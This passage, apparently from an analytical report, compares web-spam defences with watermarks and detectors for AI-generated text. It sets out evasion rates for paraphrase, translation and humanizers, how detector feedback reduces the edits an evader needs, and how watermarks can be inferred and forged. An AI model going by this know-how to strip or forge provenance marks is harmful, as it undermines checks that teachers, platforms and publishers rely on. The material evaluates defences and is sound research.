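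Google announced three spam updates in 2024, one in 2025 and four in 2026. The larger number in 2026 might mean that spammers had become more active, that Google could improve its detectors faster, or only that it chose to announce more of its changes. The updates show that Google still considers its work against spam unfinished after more than twenty-five years, but they don't show how much spam each update removed or how much of it came back.

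### Why the percentages can't form one trend

Each published percentage comes from a different kind of count, so together they don't reliably show a trend over time.

| Source | When | What the percentage describes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ntoulas and colleagues | August 2004 | English pages in MSN Search's collection that were spam | 13.8% |
| WEBSPAM-UK2006 | 2006 | Labelled .uk sites that were spam | 19.8% |
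| WEBSPAM-UK2007 | 2007 | Labelled .uk sites that were spam | 5.3% |
| John and colleagues | February 2011 | Searches with at least one malicious link in the top 100 | 36% |
| Leontiadis and colleagues | 2010 to 2013 | Google results for drug searches that redirected visitors | 38.8% |

The last two results measure different things, though they look similar. The fourth row counts any search with at least one bad link among 100, and only about 1.4% of the individual Google results were malicious. In the fifth row, well over a third of the individual results were malicious. *Measuring and Analyzing Search-Redirection Attacks in the Illicit Online Prescription Drug Trade*, an earlier study by the same team (Leontiadis, Moore and Christin), found that about a third of drug results were infected in 2010 and 2011. So the share of bad results on the same search engine at roughly the same time differed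 by a factor of more than twenty, depending on what people searched for and which attack the researchers counted.

The choice of websites matters just as much. In the 2004 data, about 70% of pages on .biz sites were spam, compared with none of the sampled .edu pages. Erdélyi and colleagues had trouble defining a single spam share for a later collection of European sites, because a few network addresses hosted thousands of spam sites each. Counting each of those sites separately gives a much higher figure than counting each spammer once.

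Methods can change partway through even a single study. From late 2011, restrictions on Google's search interface forced Leontiadis and colleagues to use a smaller random set of queries each day, averaging 64, and to collect at most 32 results per query, down from 64. They sampled their older data to match. In April 2012 they also updated their software to detect redirects that used cookies, so some of the attacks they found afterwards might have gone undetected before.

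### Repeated drops and recoveries

Drug spam in Google's results rose from 2010 to 2012 but fell in 2013, and one large campaign was nearly absent from Bing in 2011, so the record doesn't show a steady defeat for search engines. Google's own figures suggest that it was winning more or less steadily, but they are averages that outsiders can't check, and independent researchers found large amounts of spam or heavily optimised pages in the topics where spam is most profitable.

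The studies that followed attackers over time better fit a third pattern, in which a defence reduces one kind of spam and the spammers then recover by changing their method or increasing their output. The recovery sometimes takes only days. In early September 2010, visits to the fake antivirus scam suddenly dropped, probably because browsers had blacklisted the server that redirected its victims. On 7 September the attackers moved the server to a new domain, and the visits resumed.

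The recoveries weren't always complete, and a new method may cost more or bring in fewer customers than the old one. The dated examples also come mostly from two criminal trades between 2010 and 2013, so they can't establish how quickly every spammer adapts. But they do show that the result depends a lot on when somebody measures it. A researcher who checked Google's February 2011 change after a month would have found a small success, but by June there was more spam than before the change. Testing a watermark or an AI text detector in its first few weeks could mislead us in the same way.

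## How often AI text evades watermarks and detectors

Researchers can measure an evasion rate much more directly for AI text than for web spam, because they can make the text themselves. They generate it, alter it, run the detector and count both the texts it misses and the ones it catches. But they choose the alterations, and someone with a grade or an income at stake may keep looking for better ones. The published rates therefore probably understate how often determined evaders succeed and overstate how often people who change only a few words do.

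### How much of a watermark survives editing

Changing one token also resets the watermark test at the next h positions, where h is the number of earlier tokens that each seed depends on. A position therefore keeps its signal only if its own token and the h before it all survive. When an editor changes a share r of all tokens at random, the share of the signal left is about

(1 − r)^(h+1)

With h = 4, as in Raschka's account of Claude, changing a quarter of the tokens leaves 24% of the signal (0.75⁵). The z-score of the earlier 200-token text with 130 green tokens falls from 4.2 to about 1, and roughly one human text in six scores that high. Because the z-score grows with the square root of the length, the tester would need about 18 times as much text (1/0.237²) to get back to 4.2, or some 3,600 tokens (2,700 words).

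| Share of tokens changed | Signal left if h = 0 | If h = 2 | If h = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 73% | 59% |
| 25% | 75% | 42% | 24% |
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 3% |

A watermark with h = 0 uses the same green list at every position. In *Vaporizer*, Ng, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) tested one such watermark, Unigram, on texts written from 100 prompts. The average z-score fell from 8.4 to 5.5, close to the 5.9 the formula predicts, after a program replaced up to 30% of the words with synonyms. Designers still have a reason to avoid h = 0, because a list that never changes is easier for outsiders to work out.

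The formula assumes that the changes are scattered through the text. If an editor instead rewrites one continuous quarter of it, such as a long introduction, nearly three-quarters of the signal survives, whatever h is. This damages the watermark much less than changing every fourth word.

### OpenAI's figures for edited text

OpenAI tested textGrain on 400-token texts with some of the words replaced by synonyms. 樊 reports that the detector missed the watermark in 8% of unedited texts, 34% of texts with 10% of their words changed and 83% of texts with 25% changed. The false positive rate was presumably 1%, as in OpenAI's other published tests.

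These results are slightly better for OpenAI than the formula predicts with h = 4. At a false positive rate of 1%, a detection rate of 92% corresponds to an average z-score of about 3.7. If 59% of the signal survives, the average falls to 2.2 and the detector should catch 45% of the texts. If 24% survives, it should catch about 7%. With h = 2, the predictions are 65% and 23%, much closer to what OpenAI found. This suggests that simple arithmetic explains most of the loss, but it doesn't prove that textGrain uses two preceding tokens, because the calculation treats all texts as equally easy to mark.

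Dolejš (2026), in *OpenAI zavede vodoznaky pro AI text, neprůstřelné však zdaleka nejsou*, jokes that the watermark won't survive anyone who can use Word's find-and-replace function. This slightly understates the work involved. A 400-token passage has about 300 words, so changing a quarter of them by hand means finding 75 good synonyms. Software can replace the words instantly, but it does so badly. In tests by Ng and colleagues, automatic synonym replacement raised the average number of grammatical errors per text from 3.4 to 31.

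A paraphrasing model avoids this problem. The most effective one that Ng and colleagues tried cut Unigram's average z-score from 8.4 to 0.9, and its texts had almost no grammatical errors. The researchers' measure of similarity in meaning fell by 13%, but a content farm would still much rather publish these paraphrases than the texts full of bad synonyms.

According to Rijo, textGrain's signal also mostly disappears when somebody rewords or translates the text. Li Xiang, the watermark's lead author, told 樊 that for now it is useful against people who copy AI text and pass it on unchanged, but does little against careful rewriting. Li made this modest claim despite having good reason to speak well of the method, and OpenAI's figures support it.

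### Paraphrase and translation

Outsiders have tested Google's watermark, SynthID-Text, more than any other method because Google published the code. Soon after its release, Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev (2024) examined how well it resists attacks in *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*. According to press coverage of outside tests, more than 90% of attempts to remove the watermark succeeded when the detector's false positive rate was 1 in 1,000. Han, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google's SynthID*, found that detection gets much worse when the text is paraphrased, translated into another language and back, or mixed with other text.

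*Vaporizer* seems to contradict this, but Ng and colleagues counted a watermark as removed only if the text's score fell below 0.5, which is about the average for text with no watermark. Roughly half of all unmarked texts would not score that low. By this standard, their best paraphrasing model removed SynthID-Text's watermark in only 14% of cases, and translation did so in 2 to 3%. A tester who wants few false positives sets the threshold well above the average, so many of the texts they counted as still marked would in practice have passed as unmarked.

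The same applies to their Unigram results. They counted 23% of the best paraphrases as successes, those with z-scores below zero. The z-scores of the best paraphrases averaged 0.9 with a standard deviation of 1.1, so about nine in ten would fall below the 2.3 that a tester needs for a 1% false positive rate.

*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) reports even higher removal rates. After a paraphrase, the detector missed 58 of the 59 SynthID texts it had caught before, and every text marked with Unigram or the original green list. However, with this version of SynthID, the detector had caught only 20% of the marked texts before any editing. A watermark that weak is easy to remove, so this result probably overstates how fragile a well-configured watermark would be.

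Papers from the summer of 2026 give more useful rates because they fix the false positive rate at about 1%. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) started from a version of SynthID-Text that was detected in 99.9% of unedited texts. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tested a new watermark for models that send each token through only some of their parts. It used two such models, OLMoE and DeepSeek, and paraphrased the text with a small open model with seven billion parameters. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) used longer texts of 1,500 tokens and had two models take turns paraphrasing them.

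| Source | Watermark or test | Change to the text | Still detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* | SynthID-Text | Paraphrase | 35% |
| The same | SynthID-Text | German or French translation | 2% |
| *WoE Wrote It?* | Its own, on OLMoE | Paraphrase | 35% |
| The same | Its own, on DeepSeek | Paraphrase | 57% |
| *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* | Ordinary z-score | One paraphrase | 42% |
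| The same | Ordinary z-score | Eight paraphrases | 24% |

In these tests, a single automatic paraphrase evaded detection 43 to 65% of the time, and translation did so far more often. A detector that flags 1% of human texts and 2% of translated AI texts barely distinguishes between them. But Unigram kept an average z-score of 6.0 to 6.5 after text was translated into another language and back into English, probably because it has only one green list and the round trip restores many of the original words.

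The paraphrases in *WoE Wrote It?* also stayed fairly close to the originals. On a scale where unrelated texts score 0 and identical ones 1, they scored 0.63, while two answers that the model wrote to the same prompt scored only 0.13. So an evader can keep most of the text's meaning, and can do the paraphrasing with a free model small enough to run on a good laptop. Goedecke points out that, under the EU's Code of Practice, marks should be difficult to separate from the content. It's hard to see how a text watermark can meet that standard if one paraphrase removes it about half the time.

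These figures describe published methods, usually tested on small open models, and may not match the watermarks in Gemini or Claude. Sander and colleagues at Meta and Mistral compared companies' watermarks in autumn 2026, but their main results are for unedited text, and the ranking could change after editing. For example, two watermarks that are each detected in 92% of unedited texts could be detected in 65% (h = 2) and 45% (h = 4) after 10% of the tokens change.

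### Longer texts and better tests

Researchers who tested the green list in 2023 got more hopeful results. After people had heavily rewritten a text, the researchers could still detect the watermark from 800 tokens on average, with a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. Rewriting tends to leave some short phrases intact, and a long text has enough of them to reveal the watermark.

They also had language models, including GPT-3.5, do the rewriting. With 200 tokens, the detector's AUROC stayed above 0.85. AUROC, the measure used in the 2008 web spam competition, is here the chance that the detector rates a random AI text as more suspicious than a random human one. An AUROC of 0.85 is compatible with catching only about a fifth of AI texts at a 1% false positive rate, because AUROC averages the detection rate over all false positive rates, including rates of 20% or 50% that no school or newspaper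 would accept.

The 2023 finding was sound, but the watermarks that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI now use leave a weaker trace than the green list did in the same number of words. This is especially true of textGrain. Heavy rewriting also took a person a lot of work, whereas a model can now rewrite a 700-word page for about a cent.

Longer texts are still harder to get past a detector, but this advantage grows slowly with length. With h = 4, an evader who changes tokens at random has to change about 11% of them to have an even chance of getting the earlier 200-token text past a test with a 1% false positive rate. If the text is a hundred times as long, at 20,000 tokens, and has the same share of green tokens, he has to change 44%, only four times the share. A paraphrasing model can easily change that much, and because it changes long texts at the same rate as short ones, the longer text mainly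 costs the evader a few more cents.

Long documents can also hide a watermark. If someone pastes a marked passage of 400 tokens into an unmarked document, bringing the total to 4,000, the extra green tokens remain but the variance is ten times larger. A z-score of 6 for the passage drops to 1.9 for the whole document. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) searches for marked regions instead of scoring the whole document, and could still detect its watermark with confidence at this tenfold dilution. This helps with mixed documents, but not with paraphrased ones, where no region is left intact.

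Better tests can recover some of the signal from paraphrases too. On the 1,500-token texts in the table, *Stability-Aware Feature Design* raised detection from 42% to 84% after one paraphrase and from 24% to 64% after eight, though the paper describes the quality of the text as severely degraded by the eighth. A company could in principle apply such a test to text already in circulation. But the paraphrasing models in that experiment weren't set up to evade the new test, and 1,500 tokens is longer than most essays, reviews and posts.

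OpenAI's test could also be improved. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove that when a fixed share of a text has been edited, adding up the token scores, as textGrain's detector does, is never the most efficient way to use them. Their own test uses the same scores but also checks for an unusual number of very high ones, and it doesn't require knowing how much of the text was edited. Their proofs apply as texts get very long, so they don't show how much a 400-token essay would gain.

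### Post-hoc detectors on new models and humanized text

A paraphrase affects post-hoc detectors differently, because it replaces one model's writing patterns with another's. If the detector can recognize the second model's patterns, the paraphrase may not help the text evade detection.

In 2023, Krishna and colleagues tested DetectGPT, which looks for text to which a language model assigns unusually high probability. Rewriting the text with a purpose-built paraphrasing model cut DetectGPT's detection rate from 70.3% to 4.6%, at a false positive rate of 1%. *RAID* (Dugan and colleagues, 2024) tested twelve detectors on more than six million texts from eleven models. Many detectors failed when the text came from a model they hadn't seen, and some failed when the same model used different sampling settings.

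Old detectors sometimes work on new models. Binoculars detected more than 90% of ChatGPT's texts at a false positive rate of 0.01%, although it was never trained on ChatGPT. Models learn from much the same text and go through similar training, so their writing has many patterns in common. A detector that can recognise text from five models has a fair chance of recognising text from a sixth, at least until a company changes how it trains its models.

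By 2025 detector companies had begun to train their detectors on text altered to evade detection. In *DAMAGE* (2025), Masrour, Emi and Spero, who work for Pangram, studied 19 humanizers and paraphrasing tools and found that many existing detectors failed to catch the output. The researchers then added humanized text to their own detector's training data. The detector learned to catch such text, including text from some tools not in the training data, while still flagging little human writing. When they trained a humanizer specifically to beat their detector, the detector still worked against it.

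Pangram had an interest in that result and also chose the attacker. But Jabarian and Imas, who declare no financial interest, similarly found in August 2025 that Pangram's performance held up against humanizers such as StealthGPT, while the other detectors' results varied from case to case. Pangram therefore did better against this kind of evasion than the watermarks above did against ordinary paraphrasing.

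Pangram's ability to detect humanized text may not last, because humanizer companies can retrain too. They need only submit their output to Pangram and see what passes. But humanizers are sold to the public, so Pangram can buy samples of the newest ones. It can't get samples from a private tool this way, although few students or content farms are likely to go to the trouble of building one.

Detectors also take time to catch up with new models. Suppose a detector catches 99% of text from familiar models but only 60% from a new one, and retraining takes two months. If everyone moves to a new model every six months, the detector catches 86% on average. But it catches only 60% of the text from an evader who always uses the newest model in its first weeks, and a test on last year's models would not reveal this lower rate.

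### Do evaders have to win in the end?

Two well-known arguments from 2023 hold that reliable detection is impossible in principle. Sadasivan and colleagues' *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* starts from the total variation distance, or TV, between AI text and human text. AI text and human text each have some probability of falling into a given set of texts, such as all those that a detector would flag. TV is the largest difference between these two probabilities for any such set. It is 0 if AI and human text are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap.

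A detector's detection rate is the probability that AI text falls into the flagged collection, and its false positive rate is the same probability for human text. The detection rate therefore can't exceed the false positive rate plus TV. If TV is 0.1, no detector with a false positive rate of 1% can catch more than 11% of AI text. Averaging this limit over all false positive rates gives Sadasivan and colleagues' bound:

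AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With a TV of 0.1, the best possible AUROC is 0.595, barely better than guessing. With a TV of 0.5, it is 0.875.

The mathematics is correct, so the argument depends on whether the total variation distance (TV) will become small. Sadasivan and colleagues expect it to because language models are getting better at imitating people. For watermarked text, they rely on a paraphraser to remove the difference that the watermark adds. But a similar prediction by Fairoze and colleagues had not come true by 2025, when Pangram's near-perfect scores showed that TV was still large for ordinary AI text. TV might be much lower for an evader who asked for the most human-sounding text possible.

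Chakraborty and colleagues answered in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that a small difference between AI and human text becomes detectable when the tester has enough text. If a phrase appears in 55% of AI posts and 45% of human posts, the tester can learn almost nothing from a single post. But a tester who counted the posts containing that phrase would catch more than a third of AI accounts with 100 posts each, and about 95% of those with 400, while wrongly flagging 1% of human accounts.

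This reply works well for a platform that holds years of someone's posts. It applies less well to a single essay, because it assumes roughly independent samples and an essay's sentences share a subject and a style. An evader can also open new accounts to keep each record short. If TV were exactly zero, even a million posts wouldn't help, but nothing suggests that TV is close to zero for AI text.

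The other argument comes from *Watermarks in the Sand* by Zhang and colleagues, and it applies to every kind of watermark, including ones that mark a text's meaning instead of its words. It has four premises:

1. The attacker can judge whether a changed text is still a good answer to the original request.
2. He can make small random changes that fairly often keep the quality.
3. A long enough series of such changes can lead from any good answer to almost any other.
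4. The watermark test has a low false positive rate, so under any particular key it flags only a small share of all the good answers.

The first three premises imply that an attacker who keeps making changes and rejects the bad ones ends up with a more or less random good answer. The fourth implies that the test will probably not flag it. If the test has a false positive rate of 1%, he has about a 99% chance of escaping detection. He doesn't need the key, the detector, or any knowledge of how the watermark works. Zhang and colleagues also argue that he can use a weaker model than the one that wrote the text, because judging an answer is easier than writing one.

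The fourth premise is hard to give up, since a test with many false positives would be useless. The first and third premises are the weak ones. *Sandcastles in the Storm*, by Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025), tested them and found that every text still showed traces of its origin after hundreds of changes. The best automatic judges of quality were right only 77% of the time. The attack removed the watermark in 26% of cases, or 10% if human reviewers also had to approve the text.

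This shows that the method in the proof was a poor way to remove watermarks in 2025. It is much weaker evidence that watermarks in general are hard to remove, because an ordinary paraphrase often works better than that method. The proof's premises may also become more realistic as models get better at judging and rewriting text. For many evaders, the loss of quality doesn't matter much. A student who needs a decent essay about the French Revolution, for example, can accept many more versions than a company that needs an exact description of its product.

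A durable defence, in the sense used here, only has to catch a useful share of evaders, so neither argument rules one out. A watermark that removal tools defeat 60% of the time still catches the other 40%, and the proofs don't cover how much money or effort an evader will spend. But they are a reason to doubt that a better algorithm will ever solve the problem completely.

### Models that never had a watermark

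Someone who runs an open model himself doesn't have to remove a watermark, because he can choose a sampler that never adds one. In *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and colleagues tried to prevent this by putting a watermark into the model's parameters, the numbers that make up the model, so that it shows up in the text whatever sampler the user chooses. When they tried to remove it by adding random changes to the parameters, the detection rate fell to 50% only once the model was so badly damaged that its text scored 0 out of 100 for quality. That is impressive, but they used small models that are now several years old, and the result assumes that the attacker doesn't know too much about the watermark. The method also helps only if the makers of open models choose to use it, and nobody can recall the unmarked models that people have already downloaded.

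Some models without a watermark of their own may still carry a faint trace of another model's. *TextSeal* reports that a model trained on watermarked output picks up a detectable part of the watermark. This could help a company show that a rival copied its model, but it would be less useful for checking a single essay. Models trained before watermarking began can't carry the trace.

Unmarked models can matter more than watermark removal for the overall evasion rate. Suppose 100 people want to hide their use of AI. If 40 of them use an unmarked model and the other 60 reword ChatGPT's text until OpenAI's detector catches only 17%, the watermark catches about ten people. Doubling that 17% would raise the total to only about 20. A post-hoc detector can examine all 100 texts, whichever model wrote them. Li also suggests combining such signals with the watermark. If the post-hoc detector caught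 80% of the texts and its misses were independent of the watermark's, the two together would catch about 82 people, only two more than the post-hoc detector alone. The watermark could still give the tester much stronger evidence about the ten whose texts carry it.

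## Secret signals and access to the detector

Someone trying to evade a detector is more likely to succeed if they know how it works, and even more likely if they can test their text on it first. Search engines and AI companies withhold different parts of this information.

### A secret method and a secret key

Some defences depend on a secret method and get weaker once outsiders learn how they work. Others use a public method with a secret key, usually a long random number. With web encryption, for example, anyone can look up how the standard cipher works, but that doesn't help them read a stranger's bank details without the key.

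In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed that an army should be able to lose its cipher machine to the enemy without harm, as long as it keeps the key. Security engineers still follow this rule, mostly for practical reasons. Many people have to know a method to build and run it, and any of them might leak it. Engineers can replace a leaked key in minutes, but a new method can take years. Outside experts can also find flaws in a published method before an attacker does. Engineers may keep the method secret as well, but they don't want the defence to depend on that.

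Search engines relied on secret methods because ranking has no obvious place for a key. An engine has to reward features that useful pages have, and a spammer who learns which features it rewards can imitate them. If links from university websites raise a page's ranking a lot, he'll try to hack a university website. The engine could use a key to vary its rules at random, but then it would sometimes rank a worse page first.

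A watermark has a secret key. Even someone who has read everything about SynthID-Text can't work out whether the key made "grey" or "overcast" more likely in a particular sentence, which makes the watermark hard to forge. The key helps much less against removal, which doesn't require knowing the pattern. It therefore protects best against forgery, which few people want to attempt.

### How spammers learned secret ranking rules

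A search engine has to show its results to everyone, including spammers, so anyone can test the ranking rules by changing a page and then searching for it.

One result proves little, because competing pages and the ranking rules also change. But a spammer can easily make enough pages to repeat the test many times. Suppose he makes 100 pairs of pages that differ only in whether the search phrase is in the title. If titles made no difference, the page with the phrase in its title would rank higher in about 50 pairs, with a standard deviation of 5. If it ranks higher in 70, he can be confident that titles matter without ever seeing the engine's code.

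Such experiments show what helps a page today, but not which pages a future filter will remove, and often not why a page has disappeared. A Google patent granted in 2012 describes a way to make them even less informative. After someone changes a page, the search engine varies the page's rank for a while, perhaps in the wrong direction, before the rank settles. The patent doesn't prove that Google ever did this, and the method would also mislead an honest owner who had just improved a page.

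Secret rules can leak too. In May 2024, about 2,500 pages of Google's internal search documentation became public. The documents listed thousands of features that Google could record about a page or site, but not how much each one counted in ranking. Google couldn't replace all those features the way a company replaces a stolen key.

### The public PageRank score

From 2000 Google offered a browser toolbar that showed a PageRank score, from 0 to 10, for the page the user had open. The formula had been public since 1998, but calculating the scores required a copy of a large part of the web's links, which few people had. The toolbar gave everybody a rounded version of the score for free.

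This was useful to people who traded links. A buyer could look up a page's score before paying for a link on it, and a seller could charge more for a higher score. The buyer could also count the links on the page, since a page's PageRank is divided among its links.

In 2002 an American company called SearchKing began selling advertising links on other people's websites, at prices based partly on the scores Google published for those sites. Google lowered SearchKing's own score, and SearchKing sued. A federal court dismissed the case in 2003, ruling that the score was Google's opinion, which the US Constitution protects. Google was then publishing the scores that link sellers used to set their prices, while punishing companies for using them that way.

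Google stopped updating the public PageRank score in 2013 and withdrew it in 2016, but kept using PageRank internally. Link selling continued, and buyers now rely on scores published by several companies that serve the SEO industry, which base them on their own copies of the web's links. These scores are only guesses at how Google values a page, so buyers know less than before about what they are paying for.

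Google typically updated the toolbar's scores only every few months, so a spammer who built a link farm might wait months to learn whether it had worked. An online detector for AI text can return a result in seconds, which makes it much more useful for trial and error.

### Whether silence made search defences last

Pedro Dias, a former member of Google's spam team, argued in Search Engine Journal in August 2026 that secrecy made spam detection work. He writes that Google has never published how its detection operated, because that would show spammers how to evade it, and that every serious detection system in search relied on the same secrecy. He expects AI companies to be equally secretive. If one of them develops a watermark that survives paraphrasing, he thinks the public will never hear of it.

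Dias has inside knowledge, but he also has a commercial interest. In the same article he announced that he had joined geoSurge, which helps brands become visible in AI answers and competes with companies that sell AI text in bulk. His warning that hidden detectors may be better than anyone knows makes those competitors' product look riskier.

The public PageRank score supports him to some extent. But secret ranking rules didn't stop redirecting sites from spreading through Google's results for drug searches, and encrypted search, which may finally have reduced them, was a public change. Secrecy matters less when attackers can't do much about a defence even if they understand it. No large search engine has published its spam rules in full, so nobody can compare how long secret and published rules last.

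Dias's argument about watermarks is only partly convincing. Google describes its public SynthID-Text code as a reference version that is "not intended for production use", and warns that the function that turns the key and the preceding words into seeds has no cryptographic security guarantee. Dias concludes that people who quote the published weaknesses are describing demonstration code. A better function would make the pattern harder for outsiders to work out, but it wouldn't help against paraphrasing, which replaces the marked words regardless of how the seeds were calculated.

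OpenAI has also been more open than Dias predicted. It published the low detection rates for edited text, and Rijo reports that it plans to release textGrain as open source. Google and Anthropic also use a published method. On this point, the AI companies are following Kerckhoffs's principle more closely than the search engines did.

### Who can test a text in December 2026

The companies are much less open with their detectors. Rijo reports that researchers and expert organisations can apply to use OpenAI's detector, and that the company decides case by case. The detector shows only whether it found an OpenAI watermark, and nothing about the user or the prompt. OpenAI says it is keeping the tool off the public web because it could miss watermarks or give false positives. The company doesn't have the same worry about its tools for checking images and audio, which anyone can use.

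In August, Anthropic promised to offer a watermark detection API soon. By early December, the detector was in what Anthropic calls a private preview, open to regulators, journalists, researchers and other eligible organisations, as well as some businesses that must check Claude's output to meet their own legal duties. Anthropic plans to widen access but gives no date. The public can already use a free tool to check the signed metadata on Claude's files. Stellman (2026) reported in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* on 20 November that most people could not test for the text watermark.

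Google had a waiting list for its text detector in August 2025, according to Puccetti. Pangram sells its post-hoc detector to the public, so an evader can buy access.

Restricted access is somewhat at odds with the aims of the EU's Code of Practice. Under the December 2025 draft, as Li Chen and Kim describe it, third parties should be able to verify marks without the original model. A detector open only to approved organisations lets some third parties do this, but not most readers of AI text.

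### What an evader learns from a verdict

In one of the tests described earlier, SynthID-Text's watermark was still detectable in 35% of texts after one paraphrase. The student in the earlier example would save $120 worth of time by cheating and lose the equivalent of $5,000 if caught. If the school tests every essay and always acts on the result, his expected loss after one paraphrase is $1,750, so cheating isn't worthwhile.

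A public detector changes this because the student can test the essay himself and paraphrase it again if the detector finds the watermark. If each attempt has an independent 35% chance of detection, he has about a 96% chance of getting a clean version within three attempts, for a few cents. If the detector finds the watermark in all three, he can still write the essay himself before handing anything in.

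A closed detector is much less of an obstacle to a content farm. The farm's owner doesn't need to know whether any particular page will pass, because his income depends on the average across thousands of pages. If Google began to demote watermarked pages, he could also test different ways of rewriting them by comparing how the results ranked. So secrecy works best against people who have a lot to lose from one failure and no easy way to practise.

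More detailed answers from a detector also make evasion easier. In the earlier example, the 200-token text has 130 green tokens, the tester flags 117 or more, and each seed depends on the four preceding tokens. An evader who can see the exact score can keep only the changes that lower it. Slightly more than half of random changes lower the score, and those changes remove nearly two green tokens each on average.

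| What the evader can see | Changes he needs to make |
|---|---|
| Nothing, but he wants to be 95% sure of passing | About 33 |
| Only whether the detector finds a watermark | About 19 |
| The exact score | About 8 |

Someone who edits by hand will notice the difference between changing 8 tokens and changing 33, but someone who uses a paraphrasing model hardly will, because the model changes far more than 33 anyway.

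The uncertainty also affects the people who write removal tools. Dias quotes the documentation of one such tool, which concedes that "no tool can honestly certify" that a watermark is gone until the companies release public detectors. It also advises users to rewrite Claude's text with a different model, because Claude might add a new watermark to the rewrite.

This secrecy also harms honest people. If a university reports that it found Claude's watermark in an essay, the student who wrote it can't repeat the test or see whether an earlier draft gives the same result. Outside researchers can't measure how often the detector is wrong unless the company gives them access.

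### Inferring the pattern and forging it

Kerckhoffs's rule depends on the key staying secret while the system is in use. But every watermarked answer contains a little information about the pattern, because a single key favours the same words whenever the same context comes up. An outsider with enough text may be able to imitate the pattern without obtaining the key.

A forger could make malicious text appear to come from an AI company, or make a rival's honest work look machine-written. Forgery would also make genuine results less convincing, because any accused writer could claim to have been framed.

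Researchers have shown that both inference and forgery can work. An article from United Nations University describes research at ETH Zurich, presented in 2024, in which attackers could remove or forge a watermark with a success rate of over 80%, for less than $50. *TANGO* (2026), a paper on a newer watermark, reports that the attackers needed only a modest number of texts and that other researchers found a different way to recover green lists in 2025.

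Much of this research concerns the green list, which none of the three companies uses. But *DITTO* (2025) also tested forgery against SynthID-Text, the method behind Gemini's and Claude's watermarks. The detector accepted the forged texts about as readily as genuine ones. This shows that avoiding the green list isn't enough to prevent forgery, although the experiments used small open models and so don't show that anyone can forge Claude's watermark in practice.

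Some watermarks are harder to forge. In one test of *StealthInk* (2025), a method designed to hide its pattern, attackers collected answers to 30,000 prompts, and the detector accepted 29% of their forgeries. That is better than most of the results above, but the test allowed a false positive rate of up to 10%, so forged text still passed about three times as often as ordinary text would have.

Cryptographers have aimed for stronger guarantees. Puccetti describes a watermark by Christ and colleagues (2024) that no feasible amount of computing can detect without the key, even for someone who can send the model any prompts they choose. An outsider would then have no visible pattern to learn.

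*Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) describes a scheme that uses one key to add the watermark and another to check for it. Its definition of security covers an attacker who can submit texts to the checker, and one who copies part of a genuine answer and writes something else around it. With this kind of scheme, a company could in principle let people test texts without letting them forge the watermark, but they could still use the tests to remove it.

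### Limits on who can ask and what they are told

A company could let everyone use its detector but limit the number of tests. It is hard to find a limit that stops evaders without also stopping teachers. Suppose the detector caught 90% of paraphrased texts, far more than the watermarks did in the tests described earlier. An evader would need ten tests on average to get one text through, while a teacher with 120 essays would need 120. Evaders can also open extra accounts, as spammers do.

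The detector could instead flag people who submit many slightly different versions of one text. The company would have to keep the texts or fingerprints of them, and people may not want to hand over private writing to the company whose model they say they didn't use. An honest writer who tests several drafts would also look much like an evader.

Checking users' identities, as OpenAI and Anthropic now do, works better when few people have access. The chance that somebody sells access rises as more people get it. If 100,000 people at schools and newspapers could use a detector and only one in 10,000 sold tests to outsiders, evaders would have ten sellers. Vetting also lets the company decide who may check its own product, and an individual who needs only one test is unlikely to qualify.

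A yes-or-no answer, like OpenAI's, makes evasion harder than an exact score does, but careful users learn less from it. A text that barely passes the threshold gets the same answer as one with overwhelming evidence, so a journalist can't tell how strong the evidence is.

Puccetti proposes a shared verifier run by a trusted authority. Anyone could submit a text, and the verifier would look for signed metadata before passing the text to each participating company's detector. This would be the fairest arrangement for an accused writer, who wouldn't have to ask several companies for help. It would also save an evader time, because he could check his text against every company's detector at once.

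The current restrictions seem reasonable to start with, mainly because people with the strongest reason to cheat would gain most from unlimited public tests. That argument is weaker when someone has been accused, since a single test requested through an independent body would give an evader very little practice at avoiding detection.

### What changing the key can and can't do

A company that changes its key regularly limits how much anyone can learn about the pattern. If the key lasts a month, an attacker has to collect new text every month, because what he learned from the old text won't help him forge the new watermark.

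The tester also has more work to do, because a text has no reliable date and she has to try every key the company might have used. With twelve keys a year and a 1% false positive rate for each, about 11% of human texts would match at least one key by chance. To bring the total back to 1%, she has to raise the threshold for each key. With a green-list watermark, she would need about 123 green tokens in a 200-token text instead of 117, and would miss more weakly marked texts.

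Changing the key does not affect text that people have already published, because the old pattern is in the words. An attacker who has learned the key for March 2026 can write something in December with the March pattern and claim that it dates from March. A tester who still accepts the March key will accept his forgery. If she stops accepting that key, she can no longer detect the watermark in text the model did generate that month.

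## False positives and who bears them

Even with a false positive rate of 1%, how far anyone should trust a flag also depends on how much of the tested text is AI text. It also matters what happens to the writer and whether they can do anything about it.

### How many flags are wrong

Suppose a school tests 10,000 essays with a detector that catches all AI text and wrongly flags 1% of human text. If AI wrote 5% of the essays, the detector flags those 500 and 95 of the 9,500 human ones. So 95 of the 595 flags are wrong, or about one in six. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026), a study of websites that consist mostly of AI text, uses the same example to explain why detectors for the web need very low false positive rates.

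If b is the base rate, f the false positive rate and d the detection rate, then

share of flags that are wrong = f(1 − b) / (f(1 − b) + d × b)

The table applies this to the school's 10,000 essays, still with perfect detection.

| AI essays | Correct flags | Wrong flags if f = 1% | Share of flags wrong | Wrong flags if f = 0.1% | Share of flags wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 99 | 50% | 10 | 9% |
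| 5% | 500 | 95 | 16% | 10 | 2% |
| 30% | 3,000 | 70 | 2% | 7 | 0.2% |

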